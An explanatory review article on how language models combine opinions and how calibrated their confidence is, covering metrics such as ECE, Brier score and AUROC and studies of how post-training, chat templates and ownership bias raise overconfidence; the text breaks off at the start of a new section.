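# How language models differ in combining opinions and rating their own answers

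## What it means to combine opinions and to rate one's own answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it and repeats. People use these models to combine what many people or sources have written into one judgement, and also ask them how much to trust the result. Models differ in how they do both tasks, even when given the same input.

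Suppose a user pastes in five reviews of a restaurant and asks whether it is worth a visit and how sure the model is. Three reviewers loved it, one disliked it and one hated it. The model has to work out what each reviewer thought, combine the five opinions into one verdict, and say how confident it is in that verdict.

In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) applied the reading and combining steps to 474 reviews of four London restaurants. Six models labelled each review on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and the researchers averaged each model's labels to rank the restaurants. J. Sheekey came first for five models and The Ivy for the other, but the winner's lead was never more than 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

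Confidence is harder to check on matters of opinion, such as whether a restaurant is good, because nobody knows the right answer. Most experiments on confidence therefore use trivia, exam questions or arithmetic, and their results may not apply to opinions.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text only to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The result, called a base model, contains a good deal of knowledge but has not been trained to answer requests. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, it treats an instruction as text to complete, so a request to rate a restaurant might well produce more requests of the same sort.

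Everything after that stage is post-training. Instruction tuning uses pairs of prompts and good responses, and according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026) the goal is still next-token prediction, but on different text. Preference tuning uses comparisons between responses. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank responses, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Some models also go through reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule, such as a check that a response obeys a stated constraint, replaces the reward model. Papers often call a model that has gone through all of this "instruction-tuned".

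A text predictor does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation really occurs. Preference tuning instead moves probability towards the answers people like most, as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Just Ask for Calibration*. That gives some reason to expect post-training to make a model's confidence less accurate.

An assistant's input also has to mark who wrote what. The chat template does this with special markers that divide the text into user and assistant messages. According to *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the conversation is still one sequence of tokens, and two models tuned from the same base can use different markers. Because tuned models nearly always run with their template, it is easy to confuse the effects of tuning with those of the template. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident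 in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated these effects by running each model in three forms: the base model, the tuned model without the template, and the tuned model with it. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, where a family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and training recipe.

A model's context is all the text it has when it answers, and every probability it computes depends on all of that text. The context's length is counted in tokens. For the restaurant question, the context contains the template's markers, the five reviews, the question and any part of the reply the model has already written.

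### Three kinds of aggregation

Aggregation means turning several opinions or answers into one collective judgement, ranking or summary. The word covers three rather different jobs.

One way to combine opinions is to summarise what many people think. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared how well 18 models summarised written opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten public questions. A small judge model trained on human ratings scored the summaries on measures that included how well they captured an individual participant's opinion, how neutral they were and whether they would be useful for making policy. The models consistently under-represented minority positions. The judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with the human ratings, so the results are stronger evidence of this general tendency than of how the 18 models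 rank.

Another task is answering a question when the sources disagree. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gathered 458 queries with the web pages a search returned for each, and had experts label how the pages related to one another. They argue that the right response depends on the kind of disagreement.

| Relation between the sources | Example query | Fitting response | Queries |
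|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the latest figure | 62 |
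| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the false source | 5 |

The collection has only five cases of misinformation, so it provides little evidence about how models handle false sources. The context may also include answers from peers, meaning people or other models that have answered the same question. Conformity means giving the peers' answer when the model would otherwise have answered differently. This is not always a mistake, since a reasoner who updates on advice by Bayes' rule will also sometimes change its answer.

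The remaining task is to combine the answers of several models, usually by a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote cancels out errors only when they differ.

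These tasks have different standards of success, so a habit that helps with one can hurt another. Dropping a lone dissenting view helps when a user wants a release date and the dissenting page has it wrong, but it is a failure in a summary of public opinion.

### Why the rule matters

The same opinions, perfectly understood, can give different results depending on how they are combined. Suppose the model turns the five restaurant reviews into scores from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive) and gets 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0. The mean is 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6, between neutral and positive. The median, which is the middle score when they are sorted, is 4, or very positive. The majority score, the one that occurs most often, is also 4.

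If the two unhappy reviewers had quite liked the place and scored it 3 each, the mean would rise to 3.6, but the median and the majority would stay at 4, because neither depends on how unhappy the minority was. However, one malicious review can lower the mean, but would leave the median and the majority unchanged.

Rounding can matter as much as the choice of average. All four London restaurants in the study by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues averaged "positive", so their ranking depended entirely on the fractions. When the researchers rounded at every stage, the four restaurants had at most two distinct values between them.

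Two people choosing together face a further choice of rule. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gives a case with five options, rated from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest sum of ratings, although the first person would hate it. The least misery rule chooses the option whose lower rating is highest, which is D.

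Du gave 600 invented cases of this kind to three models. When told which rule to apply on a subset of the cases, the models made no errors in 1,500 trials. When asked only for a recommendation, they differed in how often they chose the option with the highest sum. Among the cases where the model settled on an option, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the highest-sum option 95.5% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 59.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 43.9%.

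All three models could do the arithmetic, so a lack of skill at applying the rules cannot explain the gap. But it would be an overstatement to say that each model has its own rule. Repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell to 55.6% when real film ratings replaced invented ones.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Confidence here means a number between 0 and 1 that is supposed to be the probability that an answer is right. There are four common ways to get this number.

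**Token-probability confidence** is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. This is simple on a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower the score. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

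A model assigns this probability to a particular string of words, so when a right answer can be worded in many ways, each wording gets only part of the probability. The probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five models fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed the question alone and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them.

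**P(True)** avoids the wording problem by asking the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question with that answer and measured the probability it assigned to the verdict "True". Models usually assign some probability to other words too, so *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False)). A model that assigns 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False" then has a confidence of 0.75.

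**Stated confidence** is the confidence in its answer that a model writes out, as a number or a phrase. Many papers call it verbalized confidence. The model can give it along with the answer or in a separate turn afterwards. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with its own range of probabilities.

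If the prompt doesn't give a numeric range for each confidence phrase, the researcher has to convert the phrases to numbers. Tian and colleagues took their numbers from a survey of 123 people. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven phrases evenly between 0 and 1. Part of any score for verbal confidence therefore comes from the conversion, not the model.

**Agreement between repeated samples** can indicate a model's confidence without asking the model to rate its answer. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers match. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared each answer with three further samples. However, a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. Of the nine wrong answers from one of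 their two models, four matched all three extra samples.

A researcher's choice of method often depends on their access to the model. Many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) notes that this often leaves only stated confidence and sampling. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates the signals further, counting written percentages and verbal hedges as two different ones.

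### Scoring confidence: ECE, Brier score and AUROC

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Measuring calibration requires many answers, and there are three common ways to summarize the results as a single number.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

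ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

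AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Take a model that answers twenty questions, ten at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group.

- **ECE.** The first group is off by 0.3 and the second by nothing. Each holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.
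- **Brier score.** At 90%, six right answers contribute 0.1² each and four wrong ones 0.9² each, or 3.30 in all. At 60% the sum is 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6² = 2.40. The total of 5.70, divided by twenty, is 0.285.
- **AUROC.** Twelve right and eight wrong answers make 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 of them, the wrong answer in 24, and 48 are ties. That gives (24 + 24) ÷ 96 = 0.5.

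Two more imaginary models, each also right on twelve questions of twenty, show why one number is not enough.

| Model | Answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | 10 at 90%, 6 right; 10 at 60%, 6 right | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| B | 10 at 90%, 9 right; 10 at 60%, 3 right | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.81 |
| C | 20 at 60%, 12 right | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

A and B have the same ECE, but a user could learn something from B's confidence and nothing from A's. C has a perfect ECE, yet its confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong answers. AUROC reflects this difference, but it depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. If B had written 9% and 6% instead of 90% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.81, while its ECE would rise to 0.525. The Brier score is sensitive to both poor calibration and poor separation of right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't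 show which is present. A useful reference point is 0.25, the Brier score for writing 50% every time, and A does worse than that.

ECE and the Brier score also depend on accuracy, which makes it harder to compare calibration between models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with models that give every answer the same confidence. If that confidence is 90%, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33, while one that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17. The second model looks far better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly.

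Good results on all three measures do not show that a model can tell its good answers to a particular question from its bad ones. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions and a confidence score that depended only on how hard each question was, not on the answer given. The score reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. A model could score well in the same way, by recognising hard questions.

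Real models can rank their answers well even when their confidence is poorly calibrated. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions each. DeepSeek Flash was right 91% of the time, but its average P(True) was only 78%, which gave an ECE of 0.133. P(True) still ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.920. Its stated confidence did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956. For Claude Sonnet 5, P(True) ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.959 and 0.937. Agreement between samples ranked answers worst for both models, with AUROCs of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the small differences could easily be chance, but the much lower scores for agreement are harder to explain that way.

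### Four explanations

Researchers explain the differences between models in four main ways.

- **Training.** Post-training alters the probabilities that a base model learned, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues regard it as the main source of poor calibration.
- **Elicitation.** Models may hold more information about their own uncertainty than they write down, a view that fits the argument of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that confidence shapes what models do.
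- **Ability.** Stronger models may simply read and weigh opinions better; in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, larger models came closer than small ones to human ratings of the same summaries.
- **The test.** Much of the measured difference may come from the prompt, the metric or the sample, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that drawing a different set of reviewers changed the winning restaurant far more often than rerunning the models did.

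All four can be partly true. For example, preference tuning could inflate the confidence percentages a model writes while its token probabilities remain informative. A test that ignores accuracy could then make the gap between two such models look larger than it is.

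## The view that training makes the difference

Models may rate their own answers differently because developers trained them differently. On this view, next-token prediction gives every base model probabilities that match its accuracy fairly well. Post-training then raises confidence by an amount that depends on the developer's data and methods.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces the problem to incentives. Developers optimise what they measure, which rarely includes calibration. Citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), the paper adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of guessing right scores 0.2 on average if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". Training for high benchmark scores therefore rewards guessing, even when a user would prefer "I don't know".

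### The first evidence, from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability the largest model gave an option closely matched how often options with that probability were right. This calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. It got much worse when they replaced an option with "none of the above", so even a base model's calibration depended on the format of the question.

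They also ran a quick check on a model after preference tuning. Its probabilities were far too extreme, but a single adjustment to the temperature T largely fixed them on three different tests. This adjustment raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2.5, an option at 97% falls to about 68% and three other options at 1% each rise to about 11%, but the order of the options stays the same. Preference tuning seemed to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it.

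OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar change in a commercial model. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 assigned to an answer generally matched the chance that the answer was right, as tested on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Post-training made this calibration clearly worse, but it greatly improved the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

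Tian and colleagues found that preference tuning generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities too, but that asking an assistant for its confidence could partly correct this. On trivia questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.024 for GPT-4, compared with 0.140 and 0.078 for the models' answer probabilities. Many of the assistants did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten samples per question. The comparison is therefore between stated confidence and agreement among the samples.

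The advantage was smaller or reversed elsewhere. On science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ECE fell only from 0.256 to 0.234 when it stated its confidence in a single guess, and stated confidence was worse for both Claude 1 and Claude 2. All of these models are several generations old.

### Six models before and after tuning

The early comparisons could not separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two in June 2026. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of token-probability confidence on MMLU for each of their six models.

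| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027, so most of the harm to calibration came from the tuning.

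The spread between models matters even more for the training view. The six base models had ECEs within about 6 points of one another, but after tuning they were 30 points apart, which is what one would expect if post-training caused the differences. The smaller model in each family lost more calibration than the larger one, so size mattered as well.

These ECEs are not directly comparable with most others, because the researchers scored a model's confidence in all four options, not just its favourite. Suppose a model gives its favourite 94% and the others 2% each, and the favourite is right 70% of the time. The usual ECE counts only the favourite, so it is 0.24. If every option counts, a quarter of the values are 24 points too high and the rest are 8 points too low, because each of the other options is right 10% of the time. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.12, half the usual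 figure.

The researchers also asked for confidence directly, using P(True), a percentage and a choice of seven phrases. Across the six models and three methods, the tuned version without the template had a higher ECE than the base model in all 18 comparisons. The template's effect was less consistent here, and with P(True) it lowered the ECE of three of the six models.

### More confidence in the model's own answers

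Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the template does harm because it marks which words are the model's own. To test this, they showed tuned models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They repeated this for all four options of each question.

The models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The researchers call this ownership bias. The table gives the average rise in confidence, in percentage points, and the average ECE in three settings.

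| Method | Rise in confidence | ECE, base model | ECE, tuned, own answer | ECE, tuned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer into the user's message requires no training, and it helped with every method. It closed about half of the gap between tuned and base models with P(True), and most of the gap with percentages. With phrases, the tuned models became better calibrated than the base models.

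Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer than in its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model takes having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in it. The base models of Kadavath and colleagues could not have done this in the same way, because nothing in their context marked which text they had written, as a chat template does.

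The size of the bias varied widely. With phrases, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in its own answers, and Llama 3.1 70B only 2.5 points. The average bias was smaller on three other tests (arithmetic word problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options), between 7.5 and 19.6 points depending on the test and method. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, also had a bias on MMLU of 7.6 points with P(True), 11.2 with percentages and 22.2 with phrases.

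On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers put each option, including the three wrong ones, in the model's turn as its "own" answer. The experiment therefore measures how a model treats an answer attributed to it, not a conclusion it has reached. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the effect.

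The ECEs were also high partly because the models judged each option separately. Exactly one of the four options is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message. The models were overconfident in the options overall, and more so when an option appeared to be their own answer.

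### When higher confidence improves calibration

Two studies from August 2026 also compared base and tuned models, and their results complicate the claim that tuning worsens calibration. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of 7- or 8-billion-parameter models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlike Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, they scored only the model's preferred answer.

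Tuning raised stated confidence in all nine combinations of model and test, with no consistent gain in accuracy. The ECE of the token probabilities got worse in all nine as well. But the ECE of stated confidence improved in six. Llama 3.1 8B shows why:

| Test | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 0.330 |
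| | Tuned | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | Base | 70.8% | 46.8% | 0.240 |
| | Tuned | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.159 |
| MMLU | Base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 0.166 |
| | Tuned | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.237 |

On every test, the base model wrote numbers near 50%, which was too low, and the tuned model wrote numbers near 90%, which was too high. Compared with 50%, 90% was closer to the actual accuracy on easy questions but further from it on MMLU. Neither version adjusted its average much to the difficulty of the test, so the apparent improvement in calibration on two of the tests is little evidence that the model had become better at judging itself.

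This probably also explains much of the conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that tuning worsened stated confidence every time. When a study scores all four options, only a quarter of the answers are right, so a general rise in confidence will almost certainly look harmful. The same rise can look like an improvement when a study scores only the preferred answer, which is right perhaps 80% of the time. Under both ways of scoring, tuning raises stated confidence and worsens the calibration of token probabilities.

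Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, ran a broader test, with 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and ten tasks. They asked whether a model's stated confidence rises and falls with its token probabilities from question to question. On the eight classification tasks, the average correlation was 0.118 for base models and 0.172 for tuned ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was weak in both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

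The ECE of stated confidence was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for tuned ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Tuning therefore made the stated numbers less accurate, but it left the link between the two kinds of confidence about as strong as before.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by how the numbers are distributed. Tuned models often have token probabilities close to 1 and stated confidence close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for either to vary. In a regression, the average and spread of a model's confidence predicted the match between token probabilities and stated confidence better than the model's family, version or type of tuning did. Training could still explain the difference, because tuning may work by raising the average and narrowing the spread. A regression that already includes both would then leave little for tuning to explain.

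### How preference tuning could raise confidence

There are two main accounts of how preference tuning makes models overconfident. One concerns the confidence they state, and the other concerns their token probabilities.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause of overconfidence in the reward model. They took pairs of responses where people had preferred one, and added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

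When two copies of the same response differed only in that score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, even when the response was one people had rejected. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, they chose the worse response much more often than without scores. The bias appeared both in a standard reward model and in a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which can also serve as a reward model.

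It is easy to see how this could spread to the language model:

1. The language model answers a question and adds a confidence score.
2. The reward model gives a higher reward to "9" than to "3", whether or not the answer is right.
3. Training makes the rewarded response more likely.
4. After many such steps, the language model writes high scores for nearly everything.

Results from language models fit the prediction. Leng and colleagues tested two models on CommonsenseQA before and after preference tuning. The models' confidence scores were spread over the scale before tuning and concentrated at the top afterwards. On six test sets, ordinary reinforcement learning raised ECE and lowered AUROC, while generally improving accuracy.

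The best evidence that the reward model is a cause comes from an experiment that changed it. When the researchers corrected its bias and repeated the training on the same prompts, the new models were better calibrated than the originals. Few other studies in this area changed a suspected cause and observed the result.

The four steps cannot fully explain the result, though. In the ordinary training run, the prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so the model had little opportunity to earn rewards for writing a high one, yet its stated confidence still became less accurate. Perhaps the reward model also scores assured wording higher, and the model learns to sound assured in ordinary answers and then does the same when it gives a confidence score, but the experiment did not test this.

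Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, offer an account of the token probabilities. They start from preference collapse, a known problem in which a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. In symbols, with π for the model's probability, collapse means that

π(preferred) ÷ (π(preferred) + π(rejected)) > share of people who prefer it

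Suppose 70% of people prefer one response and 30% the other. A model that reflected their views would split its probability 70/30, while a collapsed model might give the favourite 98%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this collapse extends from pairs of responses to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. Its accuracy may hardly change, but it now gives wrong answers with very high confidence.

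The researchers measured ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201 in four models after preference tuning. They deliberately chose models with poor calibration, so these figures may not be typical. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. One of the four was another developer's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with an ECE of 0.195, so the same base model can end up well or badly calibrated depending on who tunes it.

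Their results also provide a rough test of the idea that preference tuning only exaggerates a model's probabilities. If tuning stretched all probabilities in the same way, choosing the right temperature should restore them, as it nearly did for Kadavath and colleagues. In these four models, the best temperature removed only 42% to 60% of the ECE, so some of the error must have come from uneven changes to the probabilities or from another source.

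### The data used for instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which comes before preference tuning, may do much of the harm to calibration on its own. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained the same base model, LLaMA 7B, on two sets of instructions. One was Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated by expanding 175 examples into 52,000. The other was OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers wrote. They used equal amounts of each and measured calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU.

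Full training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. The model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated, and on MMLU it was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, but it got worse in later passes. Almost every model lost calibration as tuning went on. The loss was much smaller with LoRA, which trains a small number of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

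Zhu and colleagues suspect that the variety of the responses explains the difference. When they plotted the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. They admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether a person or a model wrote the responses.

Their last experiment is some evidence against the view that preference tuning harms calibration. They took the model tuned on Alpaca, added reinforcement learning from ranked responses, and found no significant further loss of calibration. However, they used LoRA for this stage, and LoRA had already limited the damage from instruction tuning. The rankings also came from GPT-4 rather than people. The result shows that preference tuning doesn't always make calibration worse, but it doesn't show that preference tuning is usually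 harmless.

Later work confirms that instruction tuning alone is enough. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on public instruction data, without preference tuning, and tested them on translated exam questions. The table gives the ECE of the models' token-probability confidence, averaged over 42 languages, for two of the instruction datasets.

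| Model | Base | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tulu 3 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

Calibration got worse even in languages missing from the tuning data. In Yoruba, for instance, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. The models had picked up a general tendency towards confidence that carried over into other languages, rather than simply memorising answers to familiar questions.

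Label smoothing, a small change to the training target, largely prevented this overconfidence. The target normally gives 100% of the probability to the next token in the example. Label smoothing spreads a small part of that, here a tenth, evenly over all possible tokens, so the model is never trained toward total certainty. With smoothing, the ECE of Gemma 2 2B after tuning on OpenHermes was 0.044 instead of 0.317, and its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Both runs used the same data, so the form of the target must account for most of the overconfidence in that case.

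On a second test with 29 languages, tuning instead lowered the ECE of Mistral 7B from 0.150 to about 0.13. The table also shows that the effect depends on more than the tuning data, since OpenHermes added 27 points to the ECE of Gemma 2 2B but only one point to Mistral 7B's. Calibration also worsened most for Gemma models in the experiments of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, where Google had done the tuning. Something about the Gemma base models, or the small size of some of them, may make them more likely to become overconfident when tuned.

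*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) suggests that post-training may also cause a kind of overfitting, in which a model's confidence depends more on a question's wording and less on its meaning. The paper compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on questions rephrased in several ways. The chat model's answers depended more on the phrasing. Combining answers across phrasings did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good on each phrasing.

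### Tracing stated confidence to its sources

When a model writes "90% sure", that figure might be based on training text about the subject, or only on how people write when they sound sure. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) describes a way to distinguish the two. For each answer, the method finds ten training examples that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the expression of confidence. It then estimates how much each set influenced the stated confidence, using gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters.

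Content groundness is the share of cases in which the examples about the subject have more influence. A low value would mean that the model's confidence comes mainly from phrases about confidence, whatever the question. The paper hypothesizes that larger models may be more sensitive to such superficial patterns because they have more capacity to learn them. If so, the numbers a more able model writes would not necessarily have a better basis. The method requires access to the training data, so researchers can't apply it to most commercial models.

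Other explanations involve human habits. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that models writing in English tend to be less accurate when they express certainty. It reports a two-part hypothesis from 2023. The first part is that pretraining data contain many online forum exchanges in which people often ask questions confidently and answer them with hedges, so models may learn to associate hedging with good answers. The second is that preference tuning then pushes models towards certainty, because people tend to like answers that sound sure.

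The hypothesis is plausible, and its second part fits the bias that Leng and colleagues found in reward models. Its first part would be harder to test, because the test would require training models on text with and without such exchanges. It also implies that pretraining matters as well as post-training, and that a base model may already have learned misleading habits of expression.

### What remains correlation

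Comparing a base model with its tuned version gives stronger evidence than comparing two unrelated models, because the tuned version starts from the base model's parameters. Other causes are still possible. For example, Zhang and colleagues gave their base models two worked examples and their tuned models written instructions, so part of the difference may come from the prompts.

A bigger problem is that post-training combines many ingredients, and developers rarely publish all of the data they used. Tuning raised ECE by 32 points for Gemma 3 4B but by only 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Google and Meta may have used different examples, different rewards or a different amount of training, and outsiders can't tell which of these differences mattered. Zhang and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal, and say they lack the training details needed to explain why one version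 of a model differs from the next.

Studies of what happens inside models have the same gap. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small group of components that respond to the answer a model has given, largely regardless of whether that answer is right. The paper raises the possibility that post-training strengthens this mechanism, but it examines only tuned models and leaves the comparison with earlier stages of training to future work.

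Only the experiments in which researchers trained the models themselves, as Leng, Zhu and Huang and their colleagues did, support a causal claim. They show that a reward model's bias, the choice of instruction data and the form of the training target can each change a model's calibration. However, all of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and training recipes much simpler than those behind current commercial assistants.

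Commercial post-training doesn't always lead to poor calibration either. DeepSeek Flash's stated confidence was well calibrated in the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. Its developer may have trained it to judge its own answers accurately, or the questions may have been so easy that high confidence was nearly always justified.

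## The view that models know more about their uncertainty than they report

A model may contain good information about its own accuracy and still write poor confidence scores. If so, much of the difference between models could come from how each one turns that information into a number, a phrase or a decision, and from how researchers ask for it. Ownership bias fits this view, because moving an answer into the user's message changes the stated confidence without changing the model. Saying that a model "knows" its uncertainty means only that something inside it varies with whether its answers are right.

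### Comparing two questions instead of giving a number

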